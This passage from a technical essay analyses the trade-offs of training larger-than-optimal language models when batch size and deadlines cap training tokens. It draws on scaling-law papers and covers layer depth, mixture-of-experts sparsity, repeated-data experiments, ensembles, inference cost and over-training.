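The curve fits those models closely, and for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters it gives 96 layers, the number GPT-3 has. But it describes the shapes DeepMind chose, which may not be the best ones, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say it might be only a rule of thumb.

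Suppose a developer with a fixed batch and deadline follows this trend. A model k times larger takes k^0.27 times as long over each step, so it processes k^0.27 times fewer tokens. Starting from a compute-optimal run at the token cap, and using the refitted Chinchilla exponents, the reducible loss falls to this fraction of its old value:

0.513 × k^−α + 0.487 × k^(0.27β)

The parameter term shrinks as before, but now the token term grows. The table assumes that chip utilization stays constant, so the number of chips grows in proportion to compute.

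| Model size, k | Layers | Tokens | Compute | Effective-compute gain | Gain if the same compute only widens the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 19 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 29 | 2.2 | 12 |

Effective compute peaks at 2.7 times the original when the model is about 19 times larger, which takes 8.5 times the compute. Spending the same compute on width alone would give 5.8 times the effective compute.

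If the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens, extra depth does more harm, because a run with fewer tokens also has to use a smaller batch. With the exponent of 0.47 that Zhang and colleagues measured for this growth, the gains stop when the model is only 3.5 times larger. At that size, the run uses 1.9 times the compute to get 1.4 times the effective compute.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the batch size to grow slightly faster than the number of layers. Because the two would roughly cancel, they could use a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers at every scale. If the batch stays at 4 million tokens while depth follows the trend, the largest efficient three-month run on H100 nodes trains a model with 5.3 trillion parameters and 240 layers. That run uses 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about a sixth of the 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP calculated with 100 layers.

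### Are wide, shallow models good enough?

A dense transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The earlier example of 12.6 trillion parameters in 100 layers would therefore be about 102,000 wide, which is about 1,000 times its number of layers, compared with 128 times in GPT-3. Quadrupling the parameter count through width alone would double that ratio to about 2,000.

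The most encouraging evidence for wide, shallow models comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who varied the shape of their models while holding the number of parameters roughly constant. At about 1.4 billion parameters, a model with six layers and a width of 4,288 (a width-to-depth ratio of 715) came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 (a ratio of 33). Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions did much worse than their size would suggest.

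By Kaplan's formula for loss and model size, though, a 3% difference in loss is equivalent to removing about a third of the parameters. This would matter to a developer who is short of compute, but one with idle chips could make up for it by widening the model further.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give width and depth separate terms:

loss = floor + c_D / D^(1/3) + c_width / width + c_depth / layers

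Here c_D, c_width and c_depth are constants to fit. Liu and Gore take the exponents from theory. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and this interference is inversely proportional to width. Layers mostly make similar small corrections, so adding layers averages out their errors. With coefficients fitted to the Chinchilla runs, the best width is about 64 times the number of layers. Liu and Gore report that any width-to-depth ratio from 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss, although their formula seems to imply closer to 7% at the ends of that range.

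When both the model's shape and the amount of text are optimal, the token, width and depth terms of the reducible loss are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. A developer who adds only width can reduce only the width term, which is a third of that loss. Making the model ten times larger in this way multiplies effective compute by 4.7, compared with 6.4 under the refitted Chinchilla law. The largest possible gain, however big the model gets, falls from a factor of 56 to 11.

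Even so, adding layers would not help this developer. At the compute-optimal point, 1% more layers lowers the depth term by exactly as much as 1% fewer tokens raises the token term. Otherwise the developer could have improved the run at the same compute by trading layers for tokens or tokens for layers. At the token cap with a fixed batch, adding 1% more layers means training on 1% fewer tokens, so the first extra layers bring no improvement and later ones make the model worse. This holds at any width because the law adds the terms. For 8.5 times the compute, Liu and Gore's law gives a gain of 4.4 from width alone and 2.8 with the depth trend.

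Liu and Gore's law may overstate how much shallowness raises a model's loss. With the Chinchilla coefficients, it implies that the loss of Kaplan's six-layer model would be about 0.3 higher than that of the 48-layer one, but the measured difference was at most 0.07. Liu and Gore expect the law to hold only for large, well-trained models, and six layers may be too few. They also excluded the runs with the least text from their fit, and a developer limited by batch size might train a run like those.

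The best ratio of width to depth may not be constant either. A constant ratio means that the number of layers grows as N^(1/3), slightly faster than in the Chinchilla models. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) points out that the theory available at the time couldn't justify a constant ratio as compute-optimal.

Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that depth should grow much more slowly than width as training compute C increases, with depth proportional to C^0.12 and width to C^0.34. They trained 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model with 32 layers had a loss of 2.298, compared with 2.417 for one with 64 narrower layers.

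The evidence for that result is weak, though it would suit a batch-limited developer very well. Each configuration was run once, and a single peak learning rate is reported for all of them. The 64-layer model is listed with 6.38 billion parameters in one place and 7.08 billion in another. At a width of 512, the loss rose from 3.435 to 3.468 between 16 and 24 layers and then fell to 3.441 at 32, so some of the apparent harm from added depth may be noise. A learning rate that suits shallow models could also put deep ones at a disadvantage. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work showing that training methods adjusted for depth can change how efficient deep models are.

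Fahim and Karim's fixed-depth experiments are more useful here, because they come close to what a batch-limited developer would do. The models all had 16 layers and trained on 6.4 billion tokens, and only the width varied. Increasing the width from 512 to 1,536 raised the number of parameters from 102 million to 609 million and lowered the loss by 0.39, compared with the 0.37 that the refitted Chinchilla law predicts. The last doubling of parameters lowered the loss by 0.08 rather than the predicted 0.12. This shortfall could be an early sign that depth was becoming a limit, or it could be due to a poorly tuned learning rate.

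Moderate widening looks safe. A model that starts at Liu and Gore's best width-to-depth ratio of 64 can become about eight times larger through width alone before the ratio passes 180. Nobody seems to have tested a good language model with a ratio of 1,000 or 2,000, which the largest hypothetical runs would need.

### Do reasoning tasks need more layers?

Shallow models could have a weakness that doesn't show up in the loss. A problem with several dependent steps might need several layers in sequence, because a wide layer can't do the steps in parallel. Theorists have proved that deep networks can represent some functions that shallow ones would need an enormous number of units to represent, but the proofs don't show that language tasks depend on such functions.

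The most relevant experiment listed in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* is by Petty and colleagues in 2024. They compared models with the same number of parameters but different shapes on predicting text and on compositional generalization, which means combining familiar elements in new ways. Adding depth helped less as the models got deeper.

This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't establish how many layers a frontier model needs for mathematics or programming. A model that writes out its intermediate steps runs all its layers again for each new token, which may make up for some missing depth. A developer planning an unusually shallow model would have to test a smaller version on such tasks, because the loss alone might not reveal that the model has too few layers.

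### What "larger" means with experts

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of the experts in each layer. In Tao and colleagues' example, this is four out of 128, or 3%. Each token also uses the parts that all tokens share, such as attention.

Such a model therefore has two sizes: its total parameters and the active parameters that work on each token. Only the active ones count towards compute:

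C = 6 × active parameters × D

Doubling the number of experts almost doubles the total parameter count but leaves the computation in each training step unchanged. The number of chips that can run efficiently also stays the same, because in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula it depends on the number of active parameters. To use more chips efficiently, a developer has to make the experts wider or send each token to more of them.

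Adding experts also leaves fewer tokens for each one. In the H100 example, a step has 200 slices, and each expert needs at least 591 tokens per slice to run efficiently. A batch of 4 million tokens is therefore enough for about 34 experts per layer for every active one. A model with 4 active experts out of 128 has 32 for every active one, which is just within this limit. A batch of 94 million tokens, the largest in DeepSeek's recent run, would raise the limit to about 800.

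Experts are still valuable to a batch-limited developer because they can, in principle, lower the loss without more text or longer steps. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a loss law to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. If their coefficients are applied to a model with 3.1 billion active parameters, 6.2 billion in total, and 540 billion training tokens, adding experts until the total is ten times larger lowers the predicted loss by 0.10. Making the active parameters ten times larger as well brings the reduction to 0.17, but takes ten times the compute. The extra experts provide over half of that reduction with no extra arithmetic.

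### The best number of tokens per active parameter

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Arcee's recent model was trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter but 43 per total parameter.

Several recent studies find that sparser models, in which a smaller share of the parameters is active, should train on more tokens per active parameter. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) concludes that, for a given amount of compute, developers who add experts should use fewer active parameters and more tokens. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, finds that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the total number of parameters grows.

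The size of the effect can be estimated from Sarkar and colleagues' law. The next table gives the best split of 10^22 FLOP at three levels of sparsity, calculated from their published coefficients for experts a quarter as wide as the dense block they replace.

| Inactive share | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
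| 50% | 12 billion | 6.1 billion | 270 billion | 44 | 22 |
| 95% | 62 billion | 3.1 billion | 540 billion | 173 | 9 |
| 98.5% | 151 billion | 2.3 billion | 740 billion | 325 | 5 |

The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters changes with sparsity, whether we count active or total parameters. As a model gets sparser, the optimal number of tokens grows faster than its active parameters but more slowly than its total parameters. A sparse model trained on 20 tokens per active parameter, which would be optimal for a dense model, is therefore already much larger than optimal at this scale.

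The exact ratios are uncertain, because many coefficients can change together without making the fit worse. Unlike the refitted Chinchilla law, this law implies that the best ratio falls more than fourfold when compute grows a hundredfold. If that continued to frontier scale, training a large model on little text would waste less than the earlier sections suggest. However, this result depends on the parameter exponent, which is one of the coefficients that the data don't determine precisely. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) instead recommends increasing data and active parameters together.

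### Does sparsity raise the limit on efficient training?

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, sparsity allows larger training runs on some chips but not all. On the H100, the limit is 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for sparse ones. The advantage is larger on the older A100, at 3 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29, but on the still older V100 the sparse limit is slightly lower than the dense one.

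These results depend on two assumptions that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph didn't test: that the usable batch grows with the square root of the number of experts, and that a sparse model needs 20 tokens per parameter, counting inactive ones. In their simple formula, the effects of these assumptions cancel exactly. If the batch doesn't grow, the limit depends heavily on how many tokens a sparse model needs. The table shows this for the cap of 253 trillion tokens, with one of eight experts active. It leaves out the parameters that all tokens share.

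| Tokens needed | Active parameters | Total parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 20 per parameter | 12.6 trillion | 12.6 trillion | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| Sparse, 20 per active parameter | 12.6 trillion | 101 trillion | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| Sparse, 40 per active parameter | 6.3 trillion | 51 trillion | 9.6 × 10^27 |
| Sparse, 20 per total parameter | 1.6 trillion | 12.6 trillion | 2.4 × 10^27 |

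If sparse models need more text per active parameter, as the recent studies find, and can't use larger batches than dense models, they reach the token cap with less compute. Their developers would then have a reason to train larger-than-optimal models at smaller compute budgets.

Sparse models are also harder to run efficiently. In Tao and colleagues' early experiments, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed, because the chips still had to store, synchronize and update all the parameters. They redesigned their software to reduce this overhead and trained configurations with up to 1.2 trillion total parameters on 512 chips.

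Sarkar and colleagues estimate that, on 512 chips, the sparsest model they considered takes 1.7 times as long per unit of useful arithmetic as the least sparse. Splitting the experts into narrower ones takes longer still, up to 2.66 times. If only compute counts, the sparsest model in the range they tested is always best under their law. But with 32 chips for five days, they find that a less sparse model reaches a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one, because it gets more training done in that time.

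That developer is short of chips. A developer with idle chips can accept lower utilization and could choose a sparser model, as long as the extra communication doesn't lengthen each step. If steps do take longer, adding experts lowers the token cap just as adding layers would.

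## What do experiments with few tokens per parameter show?

The gains calculated so far assume that the Chinchilla loss law holds at tokens-per-parameter ratios where few developers train models. The closest experiments come from research on scarce data, where the amount of text is also fixed and developers can still add parameters. They suggest the law is roughly right down to about two tokens per parameter and much too optimistic well below one. But the models in these experiments train on the same text many times, so the results test the batch-limited case only indirectly.

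### How far the fitted runs reach

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokens-per-parameter ratios used in 24 published sets of training runs. It lists a range of 0.036 to 341 for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. A compute-optimal model enlarged tenfold and trained on the same text has about two tokens per parameter, well inside this range.

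The lowest ratios don't fit the ranges that Hoffmann's team reported. They said they used at least 5 billion tokens and at most 16 billion parameters, which would give no ratio below 0.31 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues also left out the five runs with ratios below 0.4, so no data directly supports their refit for models more than about 50 times the compute-optimal size for their amount of training text.

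Some later studies don't come close to these ratios. Kricheli and colleagues give details for six of the 24 sets, and three of those contain no run with fewer than ten tokens per parameter. One contains only runs with exactly 100. A law fitted to runs like these can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of text. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal, the Chinchilla law reduces to

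loss = floor + (a + d / 20^α) / N^α

Only the sum in brackets affects the loss, so many different pairs of a and d fit equally well. These pairs give different predictions for a model with two tokens per parameter.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters. They fitted several laws to runs at 12 fixed ratios of tokens to parameters, between one and five, and again to a grid that combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text. The laws fitted to the grid predicted new runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. In one pair of fits on Wikipedia text, the best model size grew as C^0.36 under one fit and C^0.68 under the other. However, the grid's advantage mostly disappeared when they drew equally large subsets from other researchers' published runs, where grid-like subsets did better only about half the time.

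Hoffmann's runs cover a wide enough range of tokens-per-parameter ratios to meet the requirement of their test. In the refitted law, the loss curve is fairly flat around the optimum. The next table uses the refitted exponents to show what happens when a larger model is trained on less text to keep total compute the same.

| Model size, relative to optimal | Tokens per parameter | Rise in reducible loss | Effective compute lost |
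|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 320 | 12% | 48% |
| Half | 80 | 3% | 16% |
| Double | 5 | 3% | 16% |
| Four times | 1.25 | 13% | 49% |
| Ten times | 0.2 | 36% | 82% |

The curve is almost symmetrical because the two exponents are nearly equal. The strangely high losses of the five excluded runs suggest that the real curve may be steeper at the far end.

### Adding parameters to a fixed text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model can get on 200 million tokens of web text when compute is unlimited. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with 10 million parameters. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each for several passes through the text.

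With ordinary settings, extra parameters soon stopped helping. The 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted new text worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even though the team had chosen the best number of passes for each. The larger model was probably overfitting, which means learning details of its training text that don't carry over to other text.

Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. The usual value is 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2. Once the team tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes, every increase in model size lowered the loss.

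| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Best number of passes | Tokens processed per parameter | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.3 | 16 | 21 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 16 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 8 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The losses closely followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43, an estimate that varied by at most 0.02 when the team repeated the experiment with different random seeds. The 300-million-parameter model had already reached 3.57, so unlimited parameters would lower its loss by only 0.14. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts a reduction of 0.54. Doubling the text would help more than unlimited parameters. By Kim and colleagues' fits to runs with 200 million to 1.6 billion unique tokens, it would lower the limit by about 0.23.

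The Chinchilla law fails when there are few tokens per parameter because its two terms are independent, so it predicts the same benefit from extra parameters however little text there is. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. They tuned the settings separately for each of the 20 combinations. The difference in loss between the smallest and largest amounts of text grew with model size, so extra parameters helped less when there was less text.

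They propose a law that couples the two:

loss = floor + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ / (1 + α)))^(α / ρ)

U is the number of unique tokens, and A, B, α and ρ are fitted constants. This α is different from Chinchilla's. A higher ρ makes the change from a shortage of parameters to a shortage of text more abrupt. The team fitted both laws without the 400-million-token runs, then used them to predict those runs. The typical error was 0.006 for the coupled law and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. The coupled law also fitted Kim's runs better.

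With U in billions, Xu and colleagues' fit gives a loss limit of 3.305 for an infinitely large model trained on 100 million tokens. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 3.347, so unlimited parameters would lower the loss by another 0.04, compared with 0.32 under the refitted Chinchilla law. The coupled law isn't reliable for much larger runs, because its fitted floor of 0.306 is implausibly low for human text. But both studies find that extra parameters reduce the loss very little once a model has far less than one unique token per parameter.

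### Between seven tokens per parameter and one

A batch-limited developer is more likely to train at somewhat higher ratios of tokens to parameters. Min's study of repeated data includes some runs at such ratios. Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a pool of 1 billion unique tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data for each model and batch size.

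| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Loss, batch of 64 sequences | Loss, batch of 512 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 6.5 | 3.332 | 3.416 |
| 474 million | 2.1 | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.67 | 2.977 | 3.124 |

Each sequence has 4,096 tokens, so the batches contain about 262,000 and 2.1 million tokens. We can compare the improvements with those that the refitted Chinchilla law predicts from the parameter counts alone.

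| Increase in parameters | Predicted fall in loss | Measured, batch of 64 | Measured, batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million to 474 million | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 474 million to 1.5 billion | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The law predicts results well down to about two tokens per parameter. Below that, tripling the model's size gave about three-quarters of the predicted improvement with the smaller batch but almost none with the larger one.

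Overfitting seems to explain much of this difference. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted its training text better with the larger batch than with the smaller one, but predicted new text worse. The noisier gradients of small batches probably make memorization harder. Min also found other ways to reduce overfitting, such as joining the documents into new sequences on every pass and applying weight decay to the token embedding table. These changes, together with using one table for both input and output, lowered the larger model's loss at a batch of 512 from 3.124 to 3.030. So the model could make better use of its parameters even at that batch size.

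If fresh text behaves the same way, the estimated gain for a model up to ten times larger than optimal is about right. The gain of 19 for a model a hundred times larger and the ceiling of 56 are probably too high.

### Why repeated text is an imperfect test

A batch-limited developer usually has more text than the run can process before the deadline. The model would then see each token only once, apart from duplicates, and would have little chance to memorize it. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier law for repeated text, which adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law. The penalty grows with model size and the number of passes, but is zero for a single pass. Under that law, the near-stall at a batch of 512 wouldn't happen with fresh text. The zero penalty is an assumption built into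 the formula, not a measurement of very large models on a single pass.

The number of passes also makes the comparison between model sizes uneven. With the smaller batch, Min's 153-million-parameter model did best after 112 passes and the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 20. The extra passes made up for some of the smaller model's lack of parameters. A deadline that allows only one pass would rule this out, so the larger model's advantage could be greater than in these experiments. However, a very large model might need several passes to make good use of its parameters. Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model processed 13 tokens per parameter counting repeats, but only 0.67 unique tokens per parameter.

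Those extra passes take serial steps, which a batch-limited developer is short of. The 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 76,000 steps to reach its lowest loss at a batch size of 64, and about 3,800 steps at a batch size of 512.

Min therefore treats chips and time as separate resources and considers four situations:

- With unlimited chips and time, a developer can use whatever settings give the lowest loss.
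- With few chips but unlimited time, the developer can keep those settings and process each batch in smaller pieces.
- With unlimited chips but a deadline, the developer has to stop earlier, use a larger batch or make each step faster.
- With limits on both, the developer has to choose the batch size, the number of passes and the arrangement of chips together.

Min illustrates the third situation, the batch-limited one, with a 70-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion unique tokens. An extrapolation from the small runs suggests 214 passes with a batch of 1,536 sequences. This would use only 6,144 H100 chips but take 22.6 years. Each pass would take about 39 days, so a six-month deadline would allow fewer than five. Min calls the example illustrative because it goes far beyond the measured models and amounts of text.

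In the actual runs, larger batches did better when the deadline was short. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had time for 8,000 steps, a larger batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss, but with 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on 16 chips did better. With fresh text, the larger batch would have a further advantage because each step would process more text the model had never seen.

If the text runs out before the deadline, the repeated-data results apply more directly. Even then, the models these teams trained from scratch had at most 1.5 billion parameters and used at most 3 billion unique tokens. Settings that work at that scale may not suit a much larger model. Baron and colleagues find that the best weight decay grows as about N^0.4, so a model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times as much. With fixed settings, a larger compute budget eventually made the loss worse. A developer who tests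 a much larger model without retuning these settings could wrongly conclude that the extra parameters don't help.

### Training several models instead

A developer can also use spare chips to train an ensemble, which is a group of models whose predictions are combined after training. Each model starts from different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order. Training ten models takes ten times as many chips as training one, but no more serial steps. The models don't have to exchange data during training, so the developer could train them in different data centers.

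Kim and colleagues combined models into an ensemble by averaging the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. On 200 million tokens, the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models fell towards a limit of 3.34 as they added members, compared with a limit of 3.43 for a single model as its size increased. An ensemble of three models already had a loss below 3.43. The table compares the two approaches using their fits and the assumption that the gap between the ensemble's loss and its limit is inversely proportional to the number of members, which is close to what they found.

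| Total parameters | Loss, one model | Loss, ensemble of 300-million-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 3.51 | 3.46 |
| 1.2 billion | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| 3 billion | 3.45 | 3.36 |
| Unlimited | 3.43 | 3.34 |

Separately trained models make partly different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Kim and colleagues cite a theory in which a single model tends to learn only some of the useful features in the data, while others learn different ones. This also explains why the best settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single model. Members that make more passes over the data with less weight decay overfit more individually but combine better, and the ensemble's loss approaches 3.27 as members are added. If the members also grow in size indefinitely, the estimated loss falls to 3.17.

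This comparison makes ensembles look better than a developer limited by batch size should expect them to be. The ensemble's 300-million-parameter models made 16 passes through the text, while the 600-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models made eight. At the same batch size, the ensemble therefore needed twice as many serial steps as the larger models.

The gain also levels off quickly. If the members' errors are independent, two members bring half of the possible improvement and ten bring 90%. Kim's team found a similar pattern when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The average score on three mathematics tests was 35.8% for one model, 38.8% for two, 40.4% for four and 40.6% for eight. A model trained with the original settings on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. However, reducing the batch size had raised the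 single-model score on 4 billion tokens by almost four points, so the comparison may exaggerate how much text the ensemble saves.

For a developer near the compute-optimal split, a larger model is probably the better use of the first spare chips. Baron and colleagues fitted a law for dividing compute among model size, number of passes and number of models. Under this law, with 100 million unique tokens, a second model is worth training only above about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. At 64 passes per model, that budget can train two models of about 290 million parameters each, or 0.35 unique tokens per parameter. Beyond that point, model size and the number of passes level off, and most additional compute goes into more models. Ensembles therefore become the better choice under this law at roughly the ratios where extra parameters help little in the other studies.

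We don't know whether the same threshold applies to a single pass, because the ensembles in these studies repeated their text. With fresh text, the members might overfit less, leaving fewer errors to cancel. But a batch-limited developer could give each member different text. Ten models that each process 253 trillion tokens could together learn from ten times as much text as the token cap allows for one model, if that much text exists. Kim's and Baron's ensembles used the same text for every member, so they don't show how much using different text would help.

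To combine an eight-member ensemble into one model, Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text the ensemble generated. The resulting model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. But this second training run can't start until the ensemble has finished, so a developer would have to reserve time for it before the deadline.

Extra chips can also process an altered copy of each batch. Xu and colleagues added a second training task in which the model predicts the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden at random. The ordinary and altered copies could run on separate chips, so the second task need not make each step much longer. Adding this task lowered the loss of their 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens from 3.347 to 3.317, and with 200 million to 400 million tokens it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique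 text. The benefit was smaller for smaller models, and part of it may come from reducing overfitting, which is less of a problem when a model sees the data only once.

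## What does a larger-than-optimal model cost after training?

After training, a model runs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or generates. N is the number of parameters, or the number of active parameters in a mixture of experts. A model with ten times as large an N needs ten times the arithmetic per token, so the same chips can run about a tenth as many copies at the same speed.

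The larger-than-optimal model takes about four times as much compute to run as a compute-optimal model with the same loss. The tenfold increase in parameters overstates the effect of the batch limit because, under the refitted Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal model would itself need 2.6 times the original parameters to reach that loss.

### Memory, speed and number of copies

Reading from memory, rather than arithmetic, can limit how fast a model generates text. To generate a token, the chips have to read the parameters from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, works through a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters on a hypothetical 2027 chip. The parameters take up 5 terabytes, and the caches for 440 parallel copies take up 11 terabytes. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies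 at 45 tokens per second each. Running only 1,000 copies, with the model spread over more chips, would raise the speed to 1,350 tokens per second each.

In this estimate, the cache grows with the width of the layers. Making the model ten times larger through width alone would make the cache only 3.2 times larger, so the chips would have to read 5.3 times as much memory per step for the same 440 copies. If reading memory is the limit, the penalty is about fivefold rather than tenfold.

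DeepSeek's two recent models show a similar pattern. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 3.8 times the active parameters of V4-Flash. The percentages in *DeepSeek-V4* imply that, with a million tokens of context, Pro needs about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per token as Flash and 1.4 times as much cache.

### Training and use in one sum

Suppose a developer's deadline and batch size allow 560 billion training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 28 billion parameters, but the developer has ten times as many chips as that model needs and trains one with 280 billion parameters. The refitted law predicts a loss of about 1.97 for the larger model. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens or an over-trained 35-billion-parameter model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens would reach almost the same loss.

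Total compute over a model's life is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × tokens used after training

The table gives this total in units of 10^23 FLOP.

| Parameters | Training only | With 1 trillion tokens of use | With 10 trillion | With 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 7.6 | 8.3 | 15 | 78 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 20 | 146 |
| 280 billion | 9.4 | 15 | 65 | 569 |

The smallest model becomes the cheapest after 2.4 trillion tokens of use. Dean estimates that OpenAI's models processed about 2 trillion tokens a day in 2024, so a product used that heavily could reach that point in little more than a day.

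The difference is even larger in chip time, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. Dean assumes 10% utilization when serving users. If training runs at 50%, each operation takes five times as much chip time in use as in training, and the smallest model needs the least total chip time after only about 0.5 trillion tokens of use.

But the developer can't train the two smaller models by the deadline. At the same batch size, those models need 2.5 and 6.4 times as many steps as the largest one. Even if the critical batch size grows with the amount of data D as D^0.47, they need 1.6 and 2.7 times as many.

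### Why developers over-train

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) formalized the usual reason for over-training. It finds the model size that minimizes the total above for a given loss and expected number of tokens of use. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model with 2 trillion tokens of expected use, a developer can train a 7-billion-parameter model on more text and save 17% of the total. To match a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and saves 28%. The exact percentages are doubtful because they rely on the original Chinchilla coefficients as printed.

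Sardana's team also trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter to check whether small models keep improving with so much text. The loss was still falling at the highest ratio, though more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary ratios would predict.

Repeated attempts at the same problem strengthen the case for small models. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A model ten times larger gets only one attempt for the same compute, so it would have to succeed 89% of the time to match that. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added this effect to the Chinchilla law and found that the best models were much smaller and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They confirmed the advantage by training such models, but all had fewer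 than a billion parameters.

Their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so in practice someone has to be able to recognize the right answer. The small model's average success rate can also hide problems it never solves. If it solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is 20%, but even unlimited attempts can't get it past 50% of the problems. A larger model may be the only way to solve the rest.

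In open-weight models, which anyone can download, training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The next table combines entries from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* with ratios calculated from the developers' reports on the 2026 models.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
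|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 484 | 16 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 438 | 438 |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 2026 | 13 billion | 1,300 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 670 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 2,500 | 113 |

Sparsity partly explains these high ratios, because sparse models do best with more tokens per active parameter than dense ones. But EXAONE is dense, and its ratio is still about 22 times the Chinchilla ratio. Some developers are increasing the number of active parameters again. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 104 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, more than three times as many as Kimi K2.

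### What an over-trained developer gains first

A developer who normally over-trains can make the model much larger before its size makes training inefficient. EXAONE, for example, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. If 20 tokens per parameter is optimal, the refitted law implies that a compute-optimal run could have matched it with 45% of the compute. The developer accepts that loss in exchange for a model that is cheap to use.

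If the same developer keeps the text fixed and adds parameters, the first 1% of extra compute raises effective compute by about 1.5%. Making the model ten times larger takes ten times the training compute and raises effective compute by a factor of about 20. Each extra 1% of compute adds more than 1% of effective compute until the model is about 22 times larger, with 700 billion parameters. Beyond that size, the developer starts to lose training efficiency.

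Any increase in model size, however, makes the model more expensive to use. The tenfold larger model costs about ten times as much per token to run, even though its training was more efficient. For this developer, the only drawbacks of a larger model come after training.

### Distillation into a smaller model

A developer can try to avoid the extra compute of running a larger model by distilling it, which means training a smaller model (the student) to match the predictions of the larger one (the teacher). For each position in a text, the teacher outputs a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information for training the student than the one token that actually came next.

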